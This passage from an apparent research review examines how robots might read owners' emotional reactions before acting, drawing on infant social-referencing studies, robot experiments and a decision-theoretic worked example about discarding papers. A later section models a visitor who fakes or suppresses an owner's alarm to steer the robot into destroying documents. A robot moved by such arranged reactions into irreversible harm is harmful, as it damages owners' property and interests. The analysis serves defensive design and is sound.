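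*Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* combines this experiment with others in which parents showed fear of something new. The average effect on avoidance was 0.46 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.65. If avoidance follows a bell curve, about 68% of infants who saw a parent show fear would avoid the new thing more than the average infant in the comparison group. The effect on how afraid the infants seemed was slightly smaller, at 0.39.

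Only 11 of the 21 studies that measured avoidance found a clear effect, as did only 6 of the 17 that measured fear. But many of the studies had fewer than 50 infants, which is too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. Across all the studies, infants with an inhibited temperament, who tend to withdraw from new things, showed a larger effect on avoidance, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included only experiments.

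Studies of parents with anxiety disorders have less consistent results. Murray and colleagues found that mothers with social anxiety showed more anxiety around a stranger than other mothers did. At 10 months, their infants were no more fearful or avoidant of the stranger than other infants. By 14 months, they had become more avoidant of being picked up, but not of the stranger's approach. Aktar and Bögels add that this increase occurred in highly inhibited infants.

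In another study, Aktar and colleagues found that parents' visible anxiety predicted avoidance in 12-month-olds with a moderately or highly inhibited temperament, but a parent's history of anxiety disorders did not. At 30 months, a parent's history of social anxiety disorder predicted avoidance, but the anxiety the parent showed at the time did not. Studies also conflict on whether mothers and fathers differ. In one, fathers' anxiety predicted avoidance of the visual cliff and mothers' anxiety did not, while an earlier study with toys found no difference between parents.

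There is no good evidence that infants learn to take an anxious parent's alarm less seriously. Only three studies in the meta-analysis tested whether a parent's anxiety changes how strongly the infant responds, which was too few to combine. None found a stronger response to anxious parents on the same occasion either.

Depression causes a different problem, because depressed parents often show less emotion. Aktar and Bögels report that Peláez and colleagues suggested a depressed parent's flat expression gives infants few signals of either danger or safety. Infants might then stop consulting that parent. This had not been tested when Aktar and Bögels wrote in 2017. The nearest evidence was that infants of depressed mothers were less likely to explore toys, which could have many other causes.

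Infants may get used to a flat expression. Most become upset if their mother suddenly keeps her face still. In three studies, infants of depressed mothers were less upset by this than other infants, perhaps because they had seen a blank face more often. A fourth study found the opposite. A robot should likewise compare an owner's expression with how that owner usually looks. A blank face is more reassuring from someone who normally reacts to everything than from someone who rarely reacts.

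### Which observers to discount

Knowing how an owner usually reacts also helps the robot when the owner is anxious about everything. Suppose that 10% of the robot's planned actions are harmful. One owner winces at 60% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones, so a wince raises the probability of harm from 10% to 57%. An anxious owner winces at 90% of the harmful actions and 80% of the harmless ones. That owner notices more of the danger, but a wince raises the probability to only 11%.

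But the robot shouldn't discount all of an anxious person's reactions. Aktar and Bögels found that mothers who had anxiety disorders without depression mostly looked no more negative than other mothers during everyday play. Their anxiety may appear mainly in the situations they fear, such as meeting strangers. Similarly, an owner who winces whenever the robot carries a glass may still judge paperwork very well. The robot therefore has to learn how the owner reacts to each kind of task, which takes much longer than learning the owner's average reaction.

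An owner who hasn't noticed the danger may look just as calm as one who has checked the papers and doesn't want them. The robot can find out whether the owner has looked at the stack, but the owner may have seen only a blank page on top. Showing the owner the contract's title page would make a calm reaction much more informative.

The robot can also read someone's reaction correctly and still do wrong by acting on it. If the woman who poisoned the coffee looks relieved when her colleague dies, her face is good evidence that she wanted the colleague to die, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to help her. An owner might likewise smile as the robot feeds a flatmate's letters into a shredder. Better emotion recognition would only make the robot more certain that the owner wants the letters destroyed.

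Social referencing in infancy offers little guidance here. When an infant at the edge of a drop looks to a caregiver, the caregiver normally wants the infant to be safe, and nobody else stands to lose anything. Toddlers do learn that other people's wishes can differ from their own. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 18-month-olds, but not 14-month-olds, understood that an adult liked a food the toddlers disliked. But recognising what someone wants is different from judging whether they should have it. The robot needs to know whose letters they are, and it needs a rule against destroying other people's property that a smile from the robot's owner can't override.

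### When observers disagree

Most social referencing experiments use one adult at a time. In *Emotional Consensus Matters*, Fang and Xiao instead showed 74 toddlers, aged 12 to 24 months, videos of eight women reacting to unfamiliar objects. In each condition, four women reacted to one object with the emotions being tested, and the other four reacted neutrally to a second object. The toddlers then saw the two objects side by side.

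When all four women in the first group were sad about one object, the toddlers looked first at the other object on 59% of trials. They also spent slightly less than half their time (45%) looking at the object that made the women sad, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. When all four women were happy, the toddlers showed no reliable preference.

A second group of toddlers saw mixed reactions. Two women were sad about the object, and the other two were either happy or neutral. These toddlers divided their time almost evenly between the objects. When Fang and Xiao combined the conditions, toddlers spent 51% of their time looking at the object with mixed reactions, compared with 46% for the object with consistent ones. The difference was about half a standard deviation. Fang and Xiao suggest that mixed emotions may make toddlers more interested in an object.

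A simpler explanation is that the mixed reactions cancelled each other out, since 51% is about what we would expect if toddlers had no preference. The toddlers who saw mixed reactions were also about three months younger on average, which may have affected the comparison. The researchers measured only where toddlers looked, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have touched the objects.

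A robot shouldn't average conflicting emotions, even if toddlers do, because two horrified people and two delighted ones would average out to the same result as four people who don't care. The robot needs to find out why they disagree. One person may have read the top sheet while the others haven't, in which case the robot should read it too. Or the papers may belong to one of them, whose reaction should then count for much more than the others'. If the robot followed a majority vote, it would recycle the owner's contract when four dinner guests looked relaxed and the owner looked appalled.

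The guests may also be copying one another, so four smiles may reflect only one person's opinion. The robot could give less weight to smiles that appear just after someone else's, although people may smile together because they have all noticed the same thing.

Sometimes two people own the papers and both know exactly what they are, but one wants to keep them and the other wants to get rid of them. Reading their faces more accurately won't settle the disagreement. The robot should leave the papers on the shelf until the owners agree on what to do with them.

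## Robots and learning agents that have used human reactions

Researchers have been building robots that use people's emotional reactions to unfamiliar objects since at least 2005. Most later work uses human reactions to train agents rather than to help trained agents make choices they are unsure about. An agent could learn a task faster by watching people's faces without becoming any safer when it has to decide what to do with an unlabelled stack of papers.

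### Robots modelled on infants

*An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing* (Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, 2005) described a system that let an expressive robot, Leonardo, show social referencing much as infants do. Leonardo reads a person's emotion by imitating their face, works out what the emotion is about by following their attention, and stores the result in an emotional memory.

According to MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo*, each of the robot's expressions is paired with an internal state that is more or less positive and more or less intense. Copying a person's expression puts Leonardo in the matching state. Tone of voice also helps, because the designers gave soothing speech a fixed emotional value in advance. Leonardo gradually learns which expressions go with which states.

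To find the referent, Leonardo uses the direction of the person's head to estimate where they are looking. An object gains votes while the person or the robot looks at it and loses votes while they look elsewhere. Leonardo treats the object with the most votes as the referent. This keeps one stray glance from misleading the robot. But if the owner watched the papers for ten seconds and then frowned at a new message on their phone, the papers would still have more votes, so Leonardo would connect the frown with the papers.

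Leonardo also tags what it perceives as positive or negative, intense or calm, and new or familiar. In 2014 Sofiane Boucenna and colleagues described a robot head that learned to recognise expressions by making faces and having people imitate them. According to *Social Referencing Disambiguation with Robot Mental Imagery for Domestic Service Robots* (Fan, Jouaiti and colleagues, 2025), earlier robots of this kind watch a person's face while the person shows them an object, attach an emotion to the object, and later avoid it if the emotion was negative.

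A robot that stores only its owner's emotion has no record of what caused it. If the owner frowned because one stack of paper contained a contract, the robot may later avoid all paper, or all paper of that colour.

Leonardo's behaviour also affected how much people told it. In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, Breazeal (2009) reports that people who taught Leonardo to work a control panel treated its gaze as a request for help. They waited for it to make eye contact before giving the next hint, and they offered more guidance when it looked back and forth between several options. A home robot that visibly hesitates over the papers may therefore get a clearer reaction than one that pauses without showing why.

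Leonardo could also allow for what a person can't see. In one of Breazeal's tests, a teacher put pegs in every block except a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher but not from the learner. People who faced the teacher mostly concluded that the rule was to fill every block, while people who saw only pictures of the blocks concluded that the rule excluded the blue one. In simulation, the robot inferred the first rule when it took the teacher's viewpoint into account and the second when it didn't. A home robot could use the same method to discount an owner's calm face when a pile of magazines hides the contract from the owner.

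Another of Breazeal's experiments resembles the situation of a home robot that knows its task but not everything its owner minds. Thirty-six pairs of people built figures out of foam blocks without speaking. The learner knew which figure to build. The teacher didn't, but knew a secret rule, such as using only red and blue blocks. Teachers nodded, shook their heads and wagged their fingers, but by far their most important signals were pushing good blocks toward the learner and pulling bad ones away. Eighteen people then taught Leonardo the same tasks, and by following these movements it succeeded in 33 of 36 attempts. A home robot may likewise learn more from its owner's hands than from the owner's face when the owner is close enough to pull the papers away.

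When Thomaz and Breazeal let people reward a learning agent, they gave more positive than negative feedback throughout training, even at the start, when the agent was getting many things wrong. Breazeal thinks they were encouraging it. They also used rewards to steer what the agent did next, although its program treated every reward as feedback on its last action. The agent learned more efficiently after the researchers redesigned it to account for these habits. An owner may similarly smile at a struggling robot to encourage it, and a robot that takes the smile as approval will carry on with its mistake.

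### Learning from faces that weren't teaching

In earlier experiments on learning from faces, researchers had told people to teach the agent with their expressions. Cui and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn from people who weren't trying to teach it. Their 17 observers, mostly computer science students, watched a cartoon bus drive around a grid. The bus earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, but lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car.

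Each observer started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 a session to lease the bus, and gained or lost chips depending on how the bus performed. This gave observers a reason to care about what the researchers were measuring. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The bus switched at random between pursuing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars to give observers something to react to.

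Software measured the movements of each observer's head and facial muscles. A neural network learned to use these measurements to estimate the probability that the bus had just gained $6, lost $1 or lost $5. The network received no information about the bus or the map, so in principle it could also work on reactions to a different task.

Most reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, whereas people took almost 19 seconds on average to react to the coffee-making robot's errors. The observers had money at stake, knew the rules and had nothing else to look at. A home robot's owner is probably more like the people in the hallway.

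The agent's job was to work out which kind of object was worth $6, which cost $1 and which cost $5. There are six ways to match the three objects with the three amounts, and the agent revised the probability of each one after every event:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

Here m is one of the six matches, q is the event and x is the observer's reaction. Suppose the bus hits a roadblock, and from the observer's face the network gives a 60% chance that this cost $5, 25% that it cost $1 and 15% that it earned $6. The bus then picks up a passenger, and the network gives a 70% chance that this earned $6, 20% that it cost $1 and 10% that it cost $5. With these invented numbers, the agent's beliefs change as follows:

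| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the roadblock | After the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | −$5 | −$1 | 16.7% | 30% | 54% |
| +$6 | −$1 | −$5 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 22% |
| −$1 | −$5 | +$6 | 16.7% | 30% | 15% |
| −$1 | +$6 | −$5 | 16.7% | 7.5% | 4% |
| −$5 | −$1 | +$6 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 3% |
| −$5 | +$6 | −$1 | 16.7% | 7.5% | 2% |

The match the agent considers most likely is wrong because it swaps the two penalties. But the agent now gives a combined 76% chance to the two matches that put passengers first, so it will look for passengers. Cui and colleagues did find that people's reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 were hard to tell apart.

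Cui and colleagues then tried the method live with ten new observers. With nine of them, the bus earned more than a bus that drove at random, though that is easy to do. With seven, the agent ended up giving the highest probability to a match that led to the best behaviour, but it was close to certain in only three cases. The observers were the researchers' friends, who took part at home during the pandemic. They weren't paid and hadn't practised driving the bus, which the researchers suspect made the results worse.

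The agent's starting beliefs also mattered. In tests on recorded reactions, it found the correct match from four of six starting points. Its error was hardest to correct when it started with 90% confidence in the match that swapped the two penalties.

Six of the researchers also tried the network's task by eye. They watched one recording of each observer, with the objects disguised, and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order. The researchers averaged about 60%. The best reached about 78% and was the only one who clearly beat chance, while another did slightly worse than chance. So the faces contained the information, but most of the researchers couldn't extract much of it without knowing what had happened.

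One reason may be that smiles, a large share of the expressions, had little to do with whether the bus had just gained or lost money. Several earlier studies had treated every smile as positive feedback. Frowns and nods were more informative.

The researchers also tested the network on a second task, in which 14 of the observers watched a robot arm sort cans for recycling. Its ranking of the arm's attempts matched the true ranking fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. But this result came from averaging each attempt's score over the people who had watched it, and a home robot can usually observe only one or two people.

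Cui and colleagues had less success with the kind of judgment that would help a robot before it acts, such as before it puts someone's contract in the bag. They trained other networks to predict from people's faces whether each of the bus's moves was the best available, but these did no better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect that the moves came too quickly for the networks to separate the reactions to each one. So in this experiment, networks could infer from people's faces how an event had turned out, but not whether a move was wise.

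### Signals from the brain

Some reactions don't show on the face. When people notice an error, their brains produce an error-related potential, which electroencephalography (EEG) can detect through electrodes on the scalp. The response is involuntary, so people don't have to stop what they are doing to give it.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these responses to train a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that a stretch of EEG contained an error response. The arm then received a reward based on 1 − p, in addition to its reward for finishing the task and its penalty for collisions. For comparison, they trained one arm on a sparse reward, which covered only success and collisions, and another on a dense reward, which also measured how closely the arm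 followed an ideal path. The arms succeeded at these rates:

| Stage of training | Sparse reward | With brain signals | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Late | 0% | 39% | 54% |

The decoder's signal helped a great deal even though it was right only 70% to 90% of the time for most people. The EEG recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot. The program replayed them while the simulated arm trained, so nobody was watching the simulated arm itself.

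The program had to play a recording for each movement of the arm. If it chose the recording by checking whether the arm had made a mistake, the brain signals only gave the arm a less accurate version of information the program already had. The experiment is good evidence that an arm can learn from an error signal that is often wrong, but it can't show whether a person's brain would respond when this arm passes too close to a bottle.

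In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same recordings and varied how much they counted toward the reward. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals, 37% when the signals had a weight of 0.3, and 14% at 0.5, the highest weight. The arm also had the fewest collisions at 0.5, an average of 1.86 compared with 2.54 without brain signals.

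The researchers think the heaviest weight made the arm too cautious, which would make it a little like the crawlers who gave up on an easy slope when their mothers discouraged them. However, collision counts varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. In the earlier study the heaviest weight, 0.7, worked best, so a designer can't rely on either study to choose a safe weight.

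Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, instead measured blood flow in the brain with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). fNIRS responds more slowly than EEG but locates brain activity more precisely. They used recordings of 21 people who had either watched a robot fetch and place an object or controlled it themselves. A decoder used four seconds of brain activity to estimate how good the robot's action had been, and a simulated robot then learned from these estimates.

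Santaniello and colleagues tried using the judgments in three ways. Adding them to the reward made little or no difference. Using them to choose which past experiences the robot should learn from most gave a modest improvement. The judgments helped most when used to adjust the robot's action values, its estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. The researchers think this is because action values most directly determine what the robot does.

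Adding brain signals to the reward helped in the EEG studies but not in Santaniello and colleagues' study, possibly because they started with a learning method already known to do well on their task. By contrast, the arm in the first EEG study almost never succeeded with the sparse reward alone, so any extra guidance was valuable.

To check that the improvement came from the brain signals, the researchers corrupted some of the decoder's output at random. The improvement shrank as they corrupted more of it. The signals helped most when the robot received them at the start of training, and they no longer helped if the robot was already succeeding more than about 20% of the time. A home robot on sale will be well above that success rate on most of its tasks.

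The decoder also learned from labels produced by a nearly optimal program, not by the people whose brains the researchers measured. If someone preferred a slower route that kept well clear of a vase, the program would still label the robot's detour a mistake. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people's judgments would match the program's.

Few owners will wear an electrode cap while a robot clears the table. Measuring brain signals makes more sense for people who can't move or speak, the group Santaniello and colleagues have in mind, because a robot can't read their reactions from their faces or voices.

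### Catching mistakes from people's reactions

A robot needs less information from people to detect its own mistakes than to learn a whole task. Since 2024, teams in the ERR@HRI challenges have competed to detect robots' errors from recordings of how people behave around them.

Overall accuracy can be misleading here, because most of a good robot's actions are correct. If a robot makes 5 mistakes in 100 actions, a detector that never reports a mistake is 95% accurate.

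The case of the coffee-making robot suggests how hard it is to catch errors without also raising false alarms. If the robot had stopped only for grimaces, it would have missed about four errors in five. If it had stopped for smiles as well, it would often have stopped when there was no error.

### Looking only when unsure

Fan and colleagues built a robot that comes much closer to consulting people the way infants do. The robot, which is mobile and has one arm, picks out an object on a table when someone asks for it. It scores how ambiguous the request is, based on how many objects match and how confidently it recognises them. If the score is low, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it checks whether the person is paying attention, and waves or speaks if they aren't. It then points at the most likely object and asks.

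After the robot chooses an object, it approaches slowly and looks back and forth between the object and the person. If the person objects, it stops. This last check lets people catch a mistake the robot was confident about.

The robot relies on nods, head shakes and speech rather than reading emotion. It classifies the speech with a network trained on tweets about US airlines. Fan and colleagues say they were more interested in the practical side of social referencing than in linking emotions to objects.

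They tested the robot with 45 people on four tasks. A run scored 1 if the robot chose the right object, 0 if it failed, and 0.5 if it stopped because it detected an objection. If each person did each task once, the averages and standard deviations they report imply these results:

| Task | Average score | Right object | Stopped after an objection | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar object matches | 0.92 | 41 | 1 | 3 |
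| Several familiar objects match | 0.84 | 38 | 0 | 7 |
| The robot doesn't know the object's name | 0.89 | 36 | 8 | 1 |
| The same object again, after a shuffle | 0.90 | 39 | 3 | 3 |

Objections therefore stopped the robot 12 times, and it failed another 14 times. The objections seem to have worked well when the robot didn't know the object's name, stopping it eight times while it failed only once. But it still failed seven times when several familiar objects matched, either because people didn't object or because the robot didn't detect their objections. Some of the 12 stops may also have been false alarms, since the scores don't show whether the robot was about to take the wrong object.

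The robot also failed three times on the easiest task, in which only one familiar object matched and it should have had little reason to ask. People rated the robot as more intelligent and sensible after using it than before, but their average reliability rating stayed at 3.8 out of 5.

Fan and colleagues didn't compare their robot with one that never asks or one that asks every time, so their results can't show how much asking improved its choices, or whether asking only when unsure works as well as asking every time. None of the robot's options were dangerous either, although the researchers suggest a similar check could prevent a care robot from delivering the wrong medicine.

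The learning experiments leave a different gap, because in each of them the researchers already knew the right answer, whether it was the value of a passenger or the best path for a robot arm. They needed it to measure whether the agent had improved. But a robot consults its owner about a stack of papers because nobody has told it what the owner wants, so there is no known answer to check its choice against.

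The agents in these experiments also learned from a steady stream of reactions, so they didn't have to decide when to look. In 2020, however, Wang and colleagues combined EEG feedback with active learning, in which an agent selects the cases it gets feedback on. This can save people's attention during training, but that is different from preventing a harmful action after training.

None of the experiments described here tests whether a robot that looks at people's faces only when unsure does less harm than one that never looks. A direct test would compare at least three versions of the same robot: one that never looks, one that looks before every action, and one that looks only when unsure. Each would sort the same papers in front of owners who know which ones they want to keep. Researchers would count the contracts each version lost, the flyers it needlessly saved, and the times it interrupted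 the owner.

The papers would have to include some that the robot judges confidently but wrongly. If the researchers picked only confusing cases, the robot that looks when unsure would look almost every time and seem as safe as the one that always looks. The test would also have to run for weeks, because an owner who watches closely on the first evening may have stopped paying attention by the tenth.

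## Weighing a reaction: a decision rule with a worked example

A lost contract matters far more than a saved flyer, so counting mistakes and interruptions wouldn't be enough to show which of the three robots did best. Whenever a robot looks at its owner's face, it likewise has to weigh how bad each mistake would be, along with how likely the papers are to matter and how reliable the owner's reactions are. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way to combine these.

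### From a face to a probability

Suppose the robot can either discard a stack of papers or leave it on the table. It estimates a 70% chance that the papers are junk and a 30% chance that the owner needs them. Discarding the stack has a payoff of 1 if the papers are junk and −4 if the owner needs them. Leaving it has a payoff of 0. All the numbers are illustrative.

If the robot discards the stack without looking at anyone, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so leaving the stack is better. With these payoffs, discarding is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20%, where the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4).

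Now suppose the robot holds up the stack and looks at its owner. It sees alarm in 80% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, and calm in the rest. These rates include both the owner's failures to react and the robot's failures to read the reaction. Bayes's rule gives the chance of harm after a calm reaction:

P(harm | calm) = P(calm | harm) × P(harm) / P(calm)

Here P(harm), the chance of harm before the robot looks at the owner, is 0.3. P(calm | harm), how often the robot sees calm when discarding would be harmful, is 0.2. P(calm), how often it sees calm overall, is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.69. The chance of harm after a calm reaction is 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9%. The same calculation for alarm gives 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%. The robot should discard the stack if the owner looks calm and leave it if the owner looks alarmed.

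### What a look is worth

The value of looking is the expected gain from seeing a reaction before choosing:

V = Σ P(r) × max E[U(a) | r] − max E[U(a)], summed over both reactions r

V is the value of looking, r is the reaction (calm or alarm), and P(r) is its probability. U(a) is the payoff of action a, and E[U(a) | r] is the expected payoff of a after the robot sees r. "Max" means the robot takes the better of its two actions. The first part is the expected payoff if the robot looks before choosing, and the second is the expected payoff if it chooses now.

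After a calm reaction, discarding has an expected payoff of about 0.57. Calm reactions occur 69% of the time, so they contribute 0.39 to the overall expected payoff. After alarm, the robot leaves the stack and gets 0, the same as if it had not looked. The value of looking is therefore 0.39. If the observer never made a mistake, the value would be 0.7.

The robot should look if this value is greater than the burden of looking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to decide when a language model should ask a question. The model estimates how likely the user is to want each of several things, simulates the possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the burden of asking. With the same burden per question, it kept asking for longer in a medical diagnosis task, where a correct answer was worth 10, than in an animal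 guessing task, where a correct answer was worth 1.

The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in one set of tests, when the penalty for asking was highest, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high. A robot that overestimates its ability to read faces would likewise look at them too often.

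Looking is most valuable when the robot is close to changing its decision. With the reactions in this example, a look helps only if the chance of harm is between about 3% and 53%, and its value peaks at 0.56 when that chance is 20%. Below 3%, even an alarmed face would leave the chance of harm under 20%, and above 53%, even a calm one would leave it over 20%, so the look can't change the decision. The experienced infants whom Karasik and colleagues tested likewise used their mothers' advice mainly on drops near the limit of their ability.

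*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns this idea into a test for software agents. The test measures each hidden fact by how much worse the agent's decision could be without it, and includes control facts that don't change the plan.

The downside of looking depends on what else needs the owner's attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. They show that an agent can't find the best time to ask from its own situation alone, because its question may delay a more urgent one. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. It reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

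Wang and colleagues count the interruption to a person separately from the effort of answering. A robot that reads a person's face spares them most of that effort, but it still interrupts them if it holds up a stack and waits.

### A reaction too weak to change the choice

Suppose the robot sees alarm in only 50% of harmful cases and in 30% of harmless ones. A calm reaction then lowers the estimated chance of harm from 30% to 23%, and alarm raises it to 42%. Both figures are above 20%, so the robot leaves the stack whatever it sees, and looking has no value. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out, a signal can change someone's beliefs and still be useless for a particular decision.

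If the robot discarded the stack after a calm reaction anyway, its expected payoff would be −0.11. Better detection would help, and so would fewer false alarms, because a calm reaction would then be more common when the papers are junk. With detection still at 50%, looking would become worthwhile once false alarms fell below about 14%.

Current face-reading models may be closer to these rates than to 80% and 10%. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) provided webcam recordings of people watching videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The organisers' baseline model judged from viewers' faces whether they were watching a failure. Its scores imply that it flagged 259 of the 283 recordings made during failures and 39 of the 43 made during videos with no failure, so a robot using this model would detect alarm almost all the time.

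The other task is more relevant to a robot that checks a person's reaction before acting. Viewers watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well. The baseline's scores imply that it flagged 50 of the 77 recordings in which viewers expected a bad outcome, and 52 of the other 103. If the robot's owner were equally hard to read, checking their reaction would again be worth nothing. Three teams beat the baselines in at least one task, so better models are possible. But even a perfect model would detect only what viewers expected, and viewers could be wrong.

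### An owner who doesn't notice the danger

Suppose instead that the robot reads faces as well as it did at first, but the owner notices a hazard only half the time. When the owner doesn't notice, the robot sees calm 90% of the time, just as it does when the papers are junk. It therefore sees calm in 55% of harmful cases instead of 20%. The expected payoff from discarding after calm is now 0.63 − 0.66 = −0.03, but the robot still calculates it as 0.39. Discarding after calm breaks even when the owner notices about 54% of hazards.

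The robot loses little in this example, but its estimate is far off. It estimates a 9% chance of harm after a calm reaction, when the true figure is 21%. If it knew how often the owner missed things, it would ignore the calm reaction, leave the stack and lose nothing.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe this kind of loss for people who take advice from AI. A signal never has negative value to someone who uses it as well as possible, because they can ignore it. The actual gain is the gain from the signal's best use minus the loss from using it badly. Here the best use gains 0, and the robot loses 0.03 by using the signal badly.

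*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar mistake, in which a robot concludes that a shopper who buys an expensive product likes its flashy packaging, when the shopper couldn't properly assess the cheaper one.

The home robot has one clue that its owner is missing hazards, which is how often the owner looks calm. An owner who notices hazards as often as the robot assumes would look calm for about 69 of every 100 stacks, while one who misses half of the hazards would look calm for about 80. The robot could treat a higher rate than expected as a warning, although it might also mean that this owner's table holds more junk than average.

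### Calm that someone else has arranged

A visitor who wants the papers gone could distract the owner, or say that they are only flyers. Suppose this makes the owner appear calm in a share m of all cases, whether or not the papers matter. In those cases the robot discards everything it picks up, which has an expected payoff of −0.5. In the rest it gets the usual 0.39:

Expected payoff = (1 − m) × 0.39 − m × 0.5 = 0.39 − 0.89m

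The gain disappears when m reaches about 44%. A visitor who interferes only when the papers matter can remove it with far fewer stacks, by arranging a calm face for about 41% of the harmful ones, which is only about 12% of all stacks.

### Letting a reaction stop an action but never start one

Under a stop-only rule, the robot may cancel an action because of a reaction, but may never use a reaction to justify an action it would otherwise avoid. Without checking the owner's reaction, the robot would leave the stack that has a 30% chance of harm, so under this rule it leaves the stack even if the owner looks calm. It gives up the expected gain of 0.39, but nobody can get it to discard the stack by smiling, and an owner who looks calm because they haven't noticed the contract can't mislead it.

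If a stack has only a 10% chance of harm, discarding it without looking at the person's reaction has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the robot would discard it. If the robot looks first and stops at signs of alarm, it discards 90% of the harmless stacks and only 20% of the harmful ones, which raises the expected payoff to 0.81 − 0.08 = 0.73. A calm reaction makes the robot more confident but doesn't change its action, because it would have discarded the stack anyway.

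The table compares letting calm authorise the riskier action with letting alarm stop the safer one. In both columns, the robot acts on whatever reaction it sees, even if ignoring that reaction would be better.

| Reactions the robot sees | 30% chance of harm, discards if calm | 10% chance of harm, stops if alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| None, because it doesn't look | 0 | 0.50 |
| Alarm in 80% of harmful and 10% of harmless cases | 0.39 | 0.73 |
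| Alarm in 50% of harmful and 30% of harmless cases | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Owner notices only half the hazards | −0.03 | 0.59 |
| Someone suppresses every alarm | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Someone fakes alarm every time | 0 | 0 |
| Someone suppresses alarm at harmful stacks and fakes it at harmless ones | −1.20 | −0.40 |

If someone suppresses every alarm, the robot that treats calm as permission to act falls from 0 to −0.5. The robot that stops only at alarm returns to 0.5, which is no worse than not looking. It still gains from an owner who notices only half the hazards, because the owner's alarm prevents some mistakes and the owner's calm never causes any.

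The rule protects against less than these figures may suggest. Faked alarms remove the whole benefit of clearing the table. A person who fakes alarm at junk and hides it at contracts can push the expected payoff down to −0.4, because the robot then discards only the things it should keep. The rule does guarantee that the robot never discards anything it wouldn't have discarded without checking the person's reaction, so reactions can make the robot less useful but can't add to the harm it does by discarding things.

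This guarantee holds only if the designer sets the robot's default as if nobody were watching. If the designer let the robot discard every stack with a 30% chance of harm because the owner can always object, alarm would still only stop actions. But the robot would be treating the owner's silence as permission, and it would again lose 0.5 per stack when the owner suppressed alarm.

Checking for alarm can also lower a robot's expected payoff if it must stop at every alarm. If people show alarm in 50% of harmful cases and 30% of harmless ones, an alarm raises the chance of harm from 10% to only 16%, so discarding is still the better choice. Stopping at every alarm lowers the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.43. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives a more general version of this result, for people who judge choices by their worst case across several plausible probabilities.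 Free information can hurt them if they have to act on it, but not if they may ignore it. A designer may still want the robot to stop at every alarm, because overruling alarms requires a trustworthy estimate of how often they are false.

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that works roughly this way. It watches the user's face and listens for remarks that might be reactions to a mistake. A facial reaction has to fill more than half of a four-second window before the arm pauses. The arm then asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?", so a false alarm interrupts the task briefly instead of ending it. If the user says that nothing is wrong, the arm becomes less sensitive to facial reactions for a while.

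Researchers tested the robot arm on assembly and packing tasks with 28 people, half of whom used a version that waited for explicit complaints. The version that watched for reactions detected errors sooner, and people preferred how it handled them. However, a person who hides real problems and dismisses true alarms could make the robot less sensitive when it needs to be more sensitive.

### Harm that can't be undone

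The example sets the harm at four times the benefit of clearing the table, which may be about right for a magazine the owner wanted to finish. For the stack with a 30% chance of harm, discarding after a calm reaction stops being worthwhile once the harm exceeds 10.5 times the benefit. For a signed contract, the harm might be 100 times the benefit. A calm reaction would then justify discarding the stack only if the robot detected alarm in about 98% of harmful cases, even if false alarms stayed at 10%.

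The figure for harm should also include the later options that an action rules out. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that in a multi-step task, one early irreversible action can determine which corrections remain available. The owner of a shredded contract may have to spend time requesting a copy, and may also lose a dispute six months later.

The robot can often wait, too. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, because both give up the chance to decide later with better information. Suppose the owner is out of the room and discarding the stack has a 10% chance of causing harm. Discarding it now has an expected payoff of 0.5. Waiting until the owner returns and then checking their reaction has an expected payoff of 0.73, minus any loss from the delay. The robot should therefore wait if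 the loss from leaving the table untidy is less than 0.23.

*Metis AI* argues that systems built to maximise expected value commit too early because they treat such decisions as one-off calculations. That is true of a robot that only compares discarding the stack now with leaving it forever. But if the robot also considers leaving the stack for now and looking later, it can avoid the mistake while still maximising expected value.

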